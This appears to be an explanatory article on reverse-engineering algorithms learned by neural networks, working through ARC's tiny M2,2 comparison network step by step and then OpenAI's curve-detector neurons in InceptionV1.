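# Reverse engineering novel algorithms learned by neural networks: from unusual weight patterns to a tested mathematical model

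## What it means to find an algorithm in trained weights

Reverse engineering a neural network means working out, from its trained numbers, the procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Developers don't write this procedure line by line, as they would in ordinary software. They choose the network's general layout and a task, and an automatic process adjusts its numbers, from a handful in toy examples to many billions in the largest models, until the outputs are good. The finished network often works well without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's working assumption that the learned numbers implement "neural algorithms", which carry data through a series of steps to an output.

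Sometimes the network has learned a textbook algorithm. Algorithms that aren't in textbooks are harder to find because the investigator has no list of steps to look for.

### The parts of a network

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

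activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 computes 4 from the inputs 3 and 1. From the inputs 1 and 4 it computes −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The result after ReLU is the neuron's activation on that input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. This calculation can be used to compare numbers. The analysis accompanying *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the AI alignment research group ARC, uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. If a neuron receives the difference a − b, adding b to its output gives the larger of the two numbers.

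Neurons usually sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous one's activations as its inputs. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Its activations serve as a memory. If h is the list of current activations and x the next item, the new list is

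h′ = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

where A is the table of weights from the neurons to one another and B the weights from the input.

A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights that slides across an image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. For example, sliding the two-number kernel (−1, +1) along a row of brightness values 3, 3, 9, 9 gives 0, 6, 0. The output is large only where dark meets light.

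Attention lets one position in a sequence use information from others. It computes a matching score for each position, converts the scores into positive shares s₁, s₂, … that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …, where each v is a list of numbers computed at that position. Attention nearly copies one position's list when that position's share is close to 1, and takes a plain average when the shares are equal. Both the shares and the lists depend on the input, so attention multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, alternate attention with layers of ordinary neurons.

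### Function and algorithm

The function a network computes is the mapping from each input to its output. The algorithm is the sequence of steps that produces the output from the input, and many algorithms can compute the same function. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives the standard example, sorting a list. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Quicksort picks one element, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this on each side. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, mergesort passes through 2, 5 | 1, 8, while quicksort, if it picks the 5, passes through 2, 1 | 5 | 8. Both end at 1, 2, 5, 8, so someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which algorithm had run.

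*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to AI three levels of analysis that cognitive scientists take from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and processes it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is how neurons and circuits realise them. For a trained network, the computational level is often the easy one to identify, since people chose the training objective. The word "algorithm" is more likely to cause confusion, because it can mean either the procedure that the finished network runs or the learning algorithm that adjusted its weights. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) distinguishes the two, and an engineer can know the learning algorithm in full detail but still know very little about what the network ended up doing.

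Correct answers alone do not identify an algorithm. A trained network provides more evidence than a perfect sorting program would, because it is rarely exact. Two networks that agree on nearly every answer may fail on different inputs, or differ in how large a margin they have on the inputs they get right. An investigator can use these differences by writing down candidate algorithms, each an explicit procedure precise enough to predict numbers, and then building a targeted stimulus, an input on which two candidates predict different outputs.

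### How new is a "novel" algorithm?

Once researchers have written down the algorithm's steps, they can ask how new it is. The network may run a known algorithm on numbers encoded in an unfamiliar way. It may run a variant of a known algorithm, with one step changed or an approximation where the textbook version is exact. Or it may run a procedure with no known precedent. In practice, researchers tend to call an algorithm novel when it matches none that they knew, but it is harder to establish that it is new to the whole literature.

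A strange encoding is easy to mistake for a strange algorithm. A slide rule, for example, multiplies two numbers by laying two lengths end to end, which works because its scales place each number at a distance equal to its logarithm. Someone who measured the lengths but ignored the scales would find only addition, and might report a new way to multiply. Researchers were similarly surprised to find that some networks trained to add on a clock face, where the count starts again after a fixed number, use sines and cosines. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Neel Nanda, who worked out how one such network adds, said the method makes sense for something "built out of linear algebra".

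An investigator sees the encoding before the algorithm, so a known algorithm in an unfamiliar encoding is at first as unrecognisable as a new one. Translating it into familiar steps would show that the algorithm is known, but failing to find such a translation does not prove that it is new, because nobody can check every possible translation.

The word "same" is also a problem. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures what people mean by it. One of their examples is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. One version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes to 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The other version takes remainders and needs only three divisions for these numbers. Whether these are one algorithm or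 two is debatable, since the first carries out each division by repeated subtraction. The difference disappears when both are translated in the most natural way into the instructions of a very simple machine that writes numbers as tally marks. Blass and colleagues add that low-level code can make the intended algorithm unrecognisable, and they give chains of tiny modifications that lead from one algorithm to a quite different one with no obvious place to draw the line. A later paper of the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of distance between programs.

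Trained weights describe an algorithm at a very low level, so whether it counts as new can depend on how abstractly it is then described. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented the Pizza procedure for modular addition as "previously undescribed". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that Pizza and the better-known Clock procedure are two versions of a single scheme, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a claim of novelty means little unless its author specifies the level at which the steps are new.

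### Why the weights alone do not show the algorithm

Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its neurons to variables. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he gives the example of the instruction y = x + 5, which means nothing until we know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight determines how strongly one activation affects another, but a reader who doesn't know what either activation represents learns almost nothing from it.

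Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same outputs. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes nothing if each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). For example, a neuron with incoming weight 2, outgoing weight 3 and no bias is equivalent to one with weights 20 and 0.3. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons has d! orderings and d independent scale factors, and that the scaling fails for smoother functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. A layer of 16 neurons has 16!, or about 21 trillion, orderings.

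Weight patterns such as repetition, symmetry or a near-diagonal table can depend on how the neurons are ordered and scaled. Shuffling the neurons of a layer whose weight table is perfectly diagonal scatters the entries but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Similarly, a weight may be large only because the next one is small. Researchers therefore usually convert the network to a standard form before looking for patterns. ARC, for instance, rescales the neurons of a small recurrent network until every input weight is +1 or −1, which gives an exactly equivalent network that is much easier to read. In a recurrent network, rescaling doesn't change the weight from a neuron to itself, because the scaling factor cancels out, so that weight can be interpreted without this step.

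Standardising does not remove every ambiguity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists further changes that preserve the function: inserting neurons with zero outgoing weights, and duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Some networks have other symmetries too. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that a substantial set of weight settings has none beyond reordering and rescaling, but nobody knew at the time in which cases this holds.

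Transformers allow a more drastic change. Their layers communicate through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which they read and write only through tables of weights. One can therefore rotate the stream's whole coordinate system and adjust the tables to compensate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained language model after a small change to its normalisation step. Its error stayed almost the same, even though every coordinate now meant something different. In principle, then, no single coordinate is special, but training does favour some in practice. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which the researchers provisionally attribute to the optimiser, the routine that updates the weights.

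Neurons that pass through ReLU are different because ReLU acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. It is therefore reasonable to look for a single meaning in each neuron, but a neuron often has several. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (loosely, properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons, so single neurons or weights mix several meanings.

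*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea by storing three colours in two dimensions. Each colour is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. Reading a colour means measuring how far the stored point lies along its arrow and applying ReLU. If only red is present, the measurements are 1 for red and −½ for the other two, which ReLU sets to 0, so all three readings are correct. If red and green are both present, each reads ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every colour reads 0. The scheme works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

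Networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small ReLU networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. The data were artificial, and researchers still disagree about how far superposition explains large language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that plain neurons in these models are as sparse a set of units as those extracted by special decomposition methods.

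### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, the investigator returns to an earlier stage and tries a different description or a different way of dividing the network.

The first step, decomposing the network into parts, is probably the least settled. Neurons, attention units and whole layers are the obvious parts, but single neurons and attention units often respond to unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. The main alternative is to train a second, wider network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The sparse autoencoder is the best-known version. This method can recover more directions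 than there are neurons, as superposition would require, but it describes the activations without explaining how the weights compute them.

Describing a part means saying what activates it and what its activity then changes. A common shortcut is to collect the inputs that activate the part most and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues are rightly wary of this. They cite a study in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction inside BERT, an early language model, depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. Even randomly chosen directions tend to produce a plausible explanation. Two other methods depend less on interpretation. One is to vary a single property of the input and record the part's output at each value, which gives a response curve. The other is ablation, which means removing the part or setting it to zero and checking what stops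 working.

Investigators can also choose a concept first and then search the network for a part that matches it. This suits many purposes, but it works poorly for unknown algorithms, which may use intermediate quantities that no one has thought to look for.

Sharkey and colleagues want the field to improve validation, because researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They propose testing whether a description of a network predicts its activations on new inputs, the effect of an ablation, and preferably the network's odd mistakes, which a description fitted to its successes would miss. Investigators can also practise on networks whose algorithm they know because they set the weights themselves.

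A more demanding test is to use the explanation to build or modify a network. A hand-built replica is a network whose weights a person sets from the candidate algorithm, without any training. If it performs well, the candidate can do the task, but the trained network may still do it another way, just as quicksort and mergesort can produce the same sorted list. A substitution test examines the trained network's algorithm more directly. It replaces learned weights or activations inside that network with the ones the candidate predicts and measures how much the behaviour changes, so a wrong intermediate value can affect later computation and be detected.

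## The procedure step by step on a network with ten parameters

M2,2 is a two-neuron recurrent network that ARC trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a list of two. This is the smaller number, so for the list 3, 5 the correct answer is the first position. ARC released the network in January 2026 as part of AlgZoo. It is a good first example because a reader can check the whole analysis by hand.

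Call the two numbers x₀ and x₁, counting positions from 0 as ARC does. The network reads x₀, then x₁, and then produces a logit for each position:

h = ReLU(Whi·x₀)

g = ReLU(Whh·h + Whi·x₁)

logits = Woh·g

Here h is the pair of activations after the first number and g is the pair after the second. Whi holds the two weights from the input to the neurons, Whh the four weights among the neurons, and Woh the four weights from the neurons to the logits. That makes ten weights, and there are no biases.

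Only the difference between the logits affects the answer, so we can work with Δ = logit₁ − logit₀. The network answers position 0 when Δ is negative and position 1 when Δ is positive. Position 0 is correct if x₀ is the smaller number.

### Rescaling the neurons and recording the weights

The first step is to rescale the neurons, which removes differences in size that don't affect the output. In a recurrent network the neurons feed one another, so rescaling multiplies the weight from neuron B to neuron A by A's scaling factor and divides it by B's.

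ARC's write-up gives the ranges of the trained weights instead of their values, so a made-up network of the same kind is useful for the arithmetic. Suppose its weights are

Whi = (0.5, −4), Whh = ((−0.8, 0.15), (11.2, −0.6)), Woh = ((2, −0.125), (−2, 0.125))

where each inner bracket is a row, holding the weights into one neuron or one logit. The two weights that connect the neurons, 0.15 and 11.2, look as if they have nothing to do with each other. Now multiply the first neuron's activation by 2 and the second's by ¼, so that the input weights become +1 and −1. The 0.15 is multiplied by 2 and divided by ¼, which gives 1.2, and the 11.2 is multiplied by ¼ and divided by 2, which gives 1.4. The equivalent network is

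Whi = (+1, −1), Whh = ((−0.8, 1.2), (1.4, −0.6)), Woh = ((1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5))

and the two connecting weights turn out to be nearly the same size. Both versions give logits of 2.6 and −2.6 on the input (3, 5).

Rescaling uses only positive factors, so it cannot change a weight's sign. The opposite signs of the two input weights are therefore a real property of M2,2. This section calls the neuron with the positive input weight the plus neuron and the one with the negative input weight the minus neuron. When x₀ is positive, the plus neuron stores it and the minus neuron stays at zero. When x₀ is negative, the minus neuron stores its absolute value. If both input weights were positive, every negative x₀ would leave the memory at (0, 0), and the network could not compare −1 with −4.

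The next step is to write down the signs and rough sizes of the remaining weights. ARC found the following pattern in M2,2 after rescaling:

- The weight from each neuron to itself is negative and no larger than 1 in size.
- The weight from each neuron to the other is at least 1.
- The plus neuron raises the logit for position 0 and lowers the logit for position 1.
- The minus neuron does the reverse.

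### A first candidate

The simplest weights that fit this pattern are all +1 or −1:

Whi = (+1, −1), Whh = ((−1, +1), (+1, −1)), Woh = ((+1, −1), (−1, +1))

It is worth running these by hand on a couple of inputs to see what they do.

For the input (3, 5), the first number gives the memory ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). Multiplying this memory by Whh gives (−3, 3), and the second number contributes (5, −5). The sum is (2, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 0). The logits are then 2 and −2, so the network outputs position 0, which holds the 3.

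For the input (−1, −4), the first number gives ReLU(−1, 1) = (0, 1), which Whh turns into (1, −1). The second number contributes (−4, 4), so the sum is (−3, 3) and ReLU leaves (0, 3). The logits are −3 and 3, so the network outputs position 1, where the input is −4.

In both cases the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. To show that this always holds, we need one identity, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which is true because one of the two terms is always zero. After the first number, the memory is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). The first row of Whh computes −ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀), which is −x₀, and the second row computes +x₀. Adding the second number gives

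g = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

The first logit is the first of these minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀ by the same identity. The other logit is its negative, x₀ − x₁.

The candidate algorithm is therefore to subtract one number from the other and check the sign of the result. This is a familiar way to compare two numbers. Here, each signed quantity is split across two neurons because ReLU can't output a negative number. This is still a guess about M2,2, whose weights are not exactly ±1.

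### Choosing inputs that separate rival rules

Because the network has no biases, multiplying both inputs by a positive number k multiplies every activation and both logits by k, so the higher logit stays higher. The network must therefore give the same answer on (3, 5), (0.3, 0.5) and (300, 500). Every input except (0, 0) is a positive multiple of a point on the circle of radius 1, so an investigator can test only inputs on that circle, setting x₀ = cos θ and x₁ = sin θ and varying the angle θ. This shortcut would fail if the network had a bias, because doubling the input would not double the bias.

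x₀ is smaller than x₁ between 45 and 225 degrees and larger on the other half of the circle. The subtraction candidate predicts that Δ changes sign at exactly those two angles.

A rival rule, "pick the negative number", agrees with the candidate on half of the circle, because when the inputs have opposite signs, the negative one is also the smaller. An investigator who tried only (2, −7) and (−1, 4) could not distinguish the two rules. They differ when both inputs have the same sign, since (3, 5) has no negative number to pick and (−1, −4) has two. If the rival guesses in those cases, it gets about 75 per cent of random pairs right.

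The rival rule is also vague, and which inputs can rule it out depends on how it is made precise. One exact version gives each position a score of ReLU(−x), so more negative numbers score higher. On (−1, −4) the scores are 1 and 4, and the rule correctly chooses −4. This version fails only when both numbers are positive, as on (3, 5), where both scores are 0. Testing on (−1, −4) therefore rules out only the other version of the rule, while testing on (3, 5) rules out both.

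Rivals closer to the candidate are harder to rule out. Suppose a network switches its answer when x₁ reaches 1.01·x₀ instead of x₀. It would get about one random pair in 630 wrong, so a test on 100 random pairs would most likely miss the error. A single well-chosen pair such as (1, 1.005) would reveal it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops this point into a general theory. In that theory, whether an experiment can establish a claim about how a network computes depends on the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Two mechanisms are nearer when each trial gives less information about which one is present. Halving that information doubles the minimum number of trials, and if a trial gives none, no number of trials is enough.

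An investigator who looks only at a network's answers may learn nothing about how it produces them. To show this, He and colleagues construct two noisy networks, one with feedback among its units and one in which signals only travel forwards. At a chosen delay, the two networks' outputs have identical probabilities, so input–output experiments at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers find similar differences in networks produced by ordinary training. They trained thirty recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. By their main criterion, the smallest set of neurons carrying the answer contained two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

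For M2,2 this means recording the activations as well as the answers. The subtraction candidate predicts that on (3, 5) the activations are (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The made-up network gives the right answer, but its activations are (3, 0) and then (2.6, 0), so it is not computing 5 − 3.

### Measuring the response

To find out what such a network computes instead, hold x₀ at 1 and vary x₁. The made-up network gives this response curve:

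| x₁ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

The curve has three straight pieces. Its slope is −1 up to x₁ = 0.8, −3 from there to 1.4, and −2 after that. The curve crosses zero at x₁ = 1, as it should, but plain subtraction would have produced one straight line.

A ReLU network's response is always made of straight pieces like these, because between the points where some neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) uses this to locate the switching points from outputs alone. Its routine takes three neighbouring points on a line and compares the slope between the first two with the slope between the last two. If the slopes match, it drops the middle point. If they differ, it adds two new points, each a third of the way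 from the middle point towards a neighbour, and repeats, so that the points close in on the kinks.

In the made-up network, the kinks at 0.8 and 1.4 give the sizes of two weights in Whh. A second sweep, with x₀ held at −1, has kinks at −1.2 and −0.6, which give the sizes of the other two. Someone who has never seen these weights can therefore work them out from the kinks. Rolnick and Körding prove that, under certain conditions, this approach recovers all the weights of a layered ReLU network, up to the order and scale of its neurons.

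One of those conditions is that the function's slope changes where a neuron switches. The network with weights of ±1 does not meet this condition. Its neurons switch on and off, but the changes in slope cancel, so Δ is 2(x₀ − x₁) everywhere. A formula with no neurons gives the same outputs, and a sweep would find no kinks.

ARC did not need a sweep, because two neurons are few enough to work out every piece from the weights. A sweep is still useful as a check on that calculation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a common way to check a description is to produce a second one by a different method, and that a disagreement between the two invalidates the hypothesis. If the kinks in the outputs did not fall at the positions calculated from the weights, something in the analysis would be wrong.

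### The formula for the trained network

The trained hidden weights have the form Whh = ((−p, q), (r, −s)), where ARC's ranges put p and s between 0 and 1 and q and r at 1 or more. The output weights matter only through two positive numbers: c, the amount by which one unit of the plus neuron lowers Δ, and d, the amount by which one unit of the minus neuron raises it. So Δ = −c·g₊ + d·g₋, where g₊ and g₋ are the final activations of the plus and minus neurons.

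If x₀ is positive, the memory after the first step is (x₀, 0), and the second step gives

g₊ = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and g₋ = ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)

If x₀ is negative, the memory is (0, −x₀), and the second step gives

g₊ = ReLU(x₁ − q·x₀) and g₋ = ReLU(s·x₀ − x₁)

The plus neuron measures how far x₁ lies above some multiple of x₀, and the minus neuron measures how far it lies below another multiple. Substituting these into Δ gives an expression of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ in every case, with both coefficients positive:

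| Inputs | Active neurons | a₀ | a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0 and x₁ < p·x₀ | minus | d·r | d |
| x₀ > 0 and p·x₀ < x₁ < r·x₀ | both | c·p + d·r | c + d |
| x₀ > 0 and x₁ > r·x₀ | plus | c·p | c |
| x₀ < 0 and x₁ > s·x₀ | plus | c·q | c |
| x₀ < 0 and q·x₀ < x₁ < s·x₀ | both | c·q + d·s | c + d |
| x₀ < 0 and x₁ < q·x₀ | minus | d·s | d |

The six pieces are wedges that meet at the origin, because there are no biases to shift their edges. In the four wedges where one neuron is active, the answer is always right. In the first row, for example, Δ = d(r·x₀ − x₁) and x₁ < p·x₀. Since p ≤ 1 and r ≥ 1, x₁ is less than both x₀ and r·x₀, so x₁ is the smaller number and Δ is positive. The same argument works for the other three. Even very unequal coefficients therefore cause no mistakes in these wedges.

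The two wedges where both neurons are active are the delicate ones, because they contain the line x₀ = x₁. Here the answer changes where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, that is, where x₁/x₀ = a₀/a₁. For positive x₀ this ratio is (c·p + d·r)/(c + d), a weighted average of p and r. One of these is too small and the other too large, and the network is exactly right only if they average to 1. For negative x₀ the same must hold for q and s. These conditions can be written as

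c(1 − p) = d(r − 1) and c(q − 1) = d(1 − s)

The made-up weights satisfy both, since each side equals 0.4, so that network never makes a mistake. M2,2 nearly satisfies them, as ARC found that its a₀ and a₁ agree in both wedges to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

This gives a better description than the first candidate. The network makes two lopsided comparisons between x₁ and x₀. When the numbers are far apart, only one comparison produces an output, and its lopsidedness does no harm. When they are close, both produce outputs, and their errors almost cancel. The network is still roughly comparing by subtraction, but that description would not explain its remaining mistakes.

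### Predicting the errors

The formula implies that M2,2 is wrong only for inputs in the thin gap between the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, and the decision boundary, where the network's output changes. The width of that gap determines how often the network fails.

The line x₀ = x₁ has slope 1 and makes an angle of 45 degrees with the x₀ axis. The boundary has slope a₀/a₁, which differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near slope 1, a small change in slope changes the angle by half as much, measured in radians, so the gap is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. There is one such gap among the positive pairs and another among the negative pairs. Together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle:

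error rate ≈ 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/12,868

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000. ARC draws both numbers independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve centred on 0, so each pair is equally likely to point in any direction. The share of errors therefore equals the share of the circle. The same network would fail more often on data with many near-ties.

ARC reports that the measured error rate is very close to the prediction, but doesn't say how many samples it used. Errors this rare take many samples to measure. A million random pairs should contain about 78 errors, give or take about 9 by chance. The calculation from the weights takes only a few operations, and ARC notes that computing a₀ and a₁ exactly would make it even more precise.

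A matching error rate is good evidence, but a different formula could produce the same rate with mistakes on different inputs, so checking which inputs the network gets wrong is a stricter test. Every wrong answer should come from two numbers of the same sign that differ by no more than about 1 part in 2,000. For example, if the boundary for positive numbers lies slightly above the line x₀ = x₁, the network should be wrong on (1, 1.0002) and right on (1, 1.001) and (1, 0.9998). One wrong answer on a pair like (3, 5) would refute the formula.

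### Rebuilding the network by hand

The weights of ±1 that suggested the first candidate now serve as a hand-built replica. ARC gives these same weights and notes that they reach 100 per cent accuracy, which is higher than the trained network's. They set p, q, r and s all to 1, so both conditions hold for any c and d, and the two delicate wedges disappear.

The replica gives almost all the same answers as the trained network, but its confidence may differ. Training converts the logits into probabilities and penalises the network for giving the correct position a low probability. On (3, 5), the replica's logits of 2 and −2 correspond to a probability of about 98 per cent for position 0. Multiplying its output weights by 5 would raise this probability to almost 100 per cent and reduce the penalty without changing any answer, so training does not favour output weights of exactly 1.

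The replica's success also doesn't show that the trained network subtracts. To test this, one can put the replica's weights into the trained network a few at a time and check its answers. In the made-up network, replacing Whh with the replica's version leaves every answer correct. Replacing Woh instead moves the decision boundary to slope 1.1 for positive numbers and 0.9 for negative ones, and the network gets about 1.6 per cent of random pairs wrong. On (100, 105), for example, the final activations are 25 and 35, Δ is +20, and the network wrongly classifies 105 as the smaller.

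The substitution fails because the old output weights compensated for the uneven hidden weights, and the new ones do not. Trained weights often adjust to one another's errors, so a substitution test can fail even when the replacement works well in its own setting. The balance conditions predict this failure and its size, which the plain subtraction candidate could not do.

ARC considers M2,2 fully understood, even by the stricter bit-counting test introduced in its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Checking the pieces one at a time works because there are only six, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still describes networks with dozens to hundreds of weights as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

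The order of work carries over to other networks, and at each step a particular result should send the investigator back:

| Step | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Rescale the neurons | The outputs change |
| 2. Record signs and ranges | The pattern depends on how someone ordered or scaled the neurons |
| 3. Propose a candidate | It gives no definite output for some inputs, like "pick the negative number" on (3, 5) |
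| 4. Choose stimuli | The candidate and its closest rival predict the same result on all of them |
| 5. Measure outputs and activations | Kinks appear where the weights allow none, or doubling the input does not double the output |
| 6. Write the formula | It gives the right answers but the wrong activations |
| 7. Test it | The error rate differs by more than chance allows, or errors occur outside the predicted gap |
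| 8. Rebuild by hand | The replica makes mistakes, or a substitution causes damage that the formula does not predict |

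## Curve detectors and learned optimizers, 2020–2021

M2,2 is small enough that researchers can derive its whole response curve from its weights. In larger networks, they often have to measure responses first and then use them to interpret the weights. A team at OpenAI did this for ten neurons in an image classifier, and a team at Google did it for recurrent networks that train other networks.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

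InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its training does not directly reward finding curves, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron has a preferred orientation and responds less as the curve rotates away from it. Together, the ten preferred orientations cover most of the circle.

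*High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. That article is about a stranger discovery in the preceding layer, fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Although curve detectors were familiar, nobody knew how the network detects curves. The team thought the procedure was worth recovering because they regarded curve detection across varied photographs as arguably unsolved in classical computer vision.

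### The same weights, rotated

Many of the inputs to these neurons come from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. Each connection between an early detector and a later one is a 5×5 grid of weights. If the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along the arc. If the two neurons respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

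For a later detector with a different orientation, the grids show nearly the same pattern, rotated. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with the equation

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where x is a patch of image, f(x) is the list of ten activations and g is a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Rotating the image has the same effect as moving every activation along to the next neuron in the family. If the first detector has an activation of 8 on some patch, the second should have about 8 on the rotated patch. The equation holds only approximately, because the real neurons are unevenly spaced.

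To display the pattern, the researchers chose four detectors 90 degrees apart for their clean weights and arranged the grids in a table. Positive weights are on the diagonal, where the orientations match. Each grid is the product of two successive sets of weights and leaves out a ReLU between them, so it slightly simplifies the network. The diagonal appears only after someone has sorted the neurons by orientation, which fits Olah's recommendation in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* to study neurons before weights.

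A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) partly explains why such repetition arises. It applies to networks whose output changes in a regular way when the input is, say, rotated. Under a condition that roughly means the function determines the weights, some choice of weights computes the same function and gives every layer the same symmetry. InceptionV1 has such symmetry loosely at best, because most photographs have a right way up.

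### Drawn curves and drawn angles

Because photographs are not labeled with the orientation and radius of the curves in them, the OpenAI team wrote a program to draw curves, varied those two properties, and recorded each neuron's activation as a heatmap. This is a standard method in visual neuroscience. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet. That figure is less extreme than it sounds, because the activations have a longer tail than a normal distribution, but a plain line drawing is still among the strongest stimuli for the neuron.

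The active region of the heatmap is a triangle because a neuron responds to gentle curves only within a narrow range of orientations and to tight curves within a wide one. This makes sense if the neuron adds up evidence along an arc, since a tight curve passes through more directions than a gentle one, and a full circle passes through all of them. Colour and whether the shape was filled in made little difference to the response.

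The neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and even respond weakly to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. The team tested this with drawings of angles. The heatmap shows two thin lines of activation, one for each arm of the angle. Each line marks the drawings in which that arm runs along the tangent of the preferred curve. Activation is highest where the lines on the heatmap meet, where the angle looks most like the curve.

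The team then drew a series of shapes between an angle and an arc. Peak activation rose as the corner became rounder, and the gap between the two lines filled in until it formed the triangle. The neurons respond to corners less than to curves, and about as much as expected given the overlap between the two shapes. This rules out the simplest form of the rival hypothesis, although the team could not test every possible shape.

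### Do drawings miss what happens on photographs?

A neuron that responds well to drawn curves might still respond mostly to other things in photographs. The team therefore split "this neuron detects curves" into several claims, because each needs different evidence.

Causality is the claim that the curve itself activates the neuron, rather than something that often accompanies curves. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks. To rule out such coincidences, the team used feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise one neuron's activation. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, so the method does not depend on what occurs together in photographs. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure also rewarded variety.

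Generality is the claim that the neurons respond to many kinds of curves. The drawings are the best evidence for it, and the team supported them with photographs. When they rotated images that strongly activated one detector, its activation fell in a roughly bell-shaped curve while the next detector's rose.

Purity, the claim that the neuron has no important second function, is the hardest to establish. Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 images for 3b:379 by hand without seeing their activations. The team had sampled equal numbers of images from each band of 100 activation units so that rare strong responses would be well represented. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve" (a curve more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation). The labelled groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves highest and opposing curves lowest.

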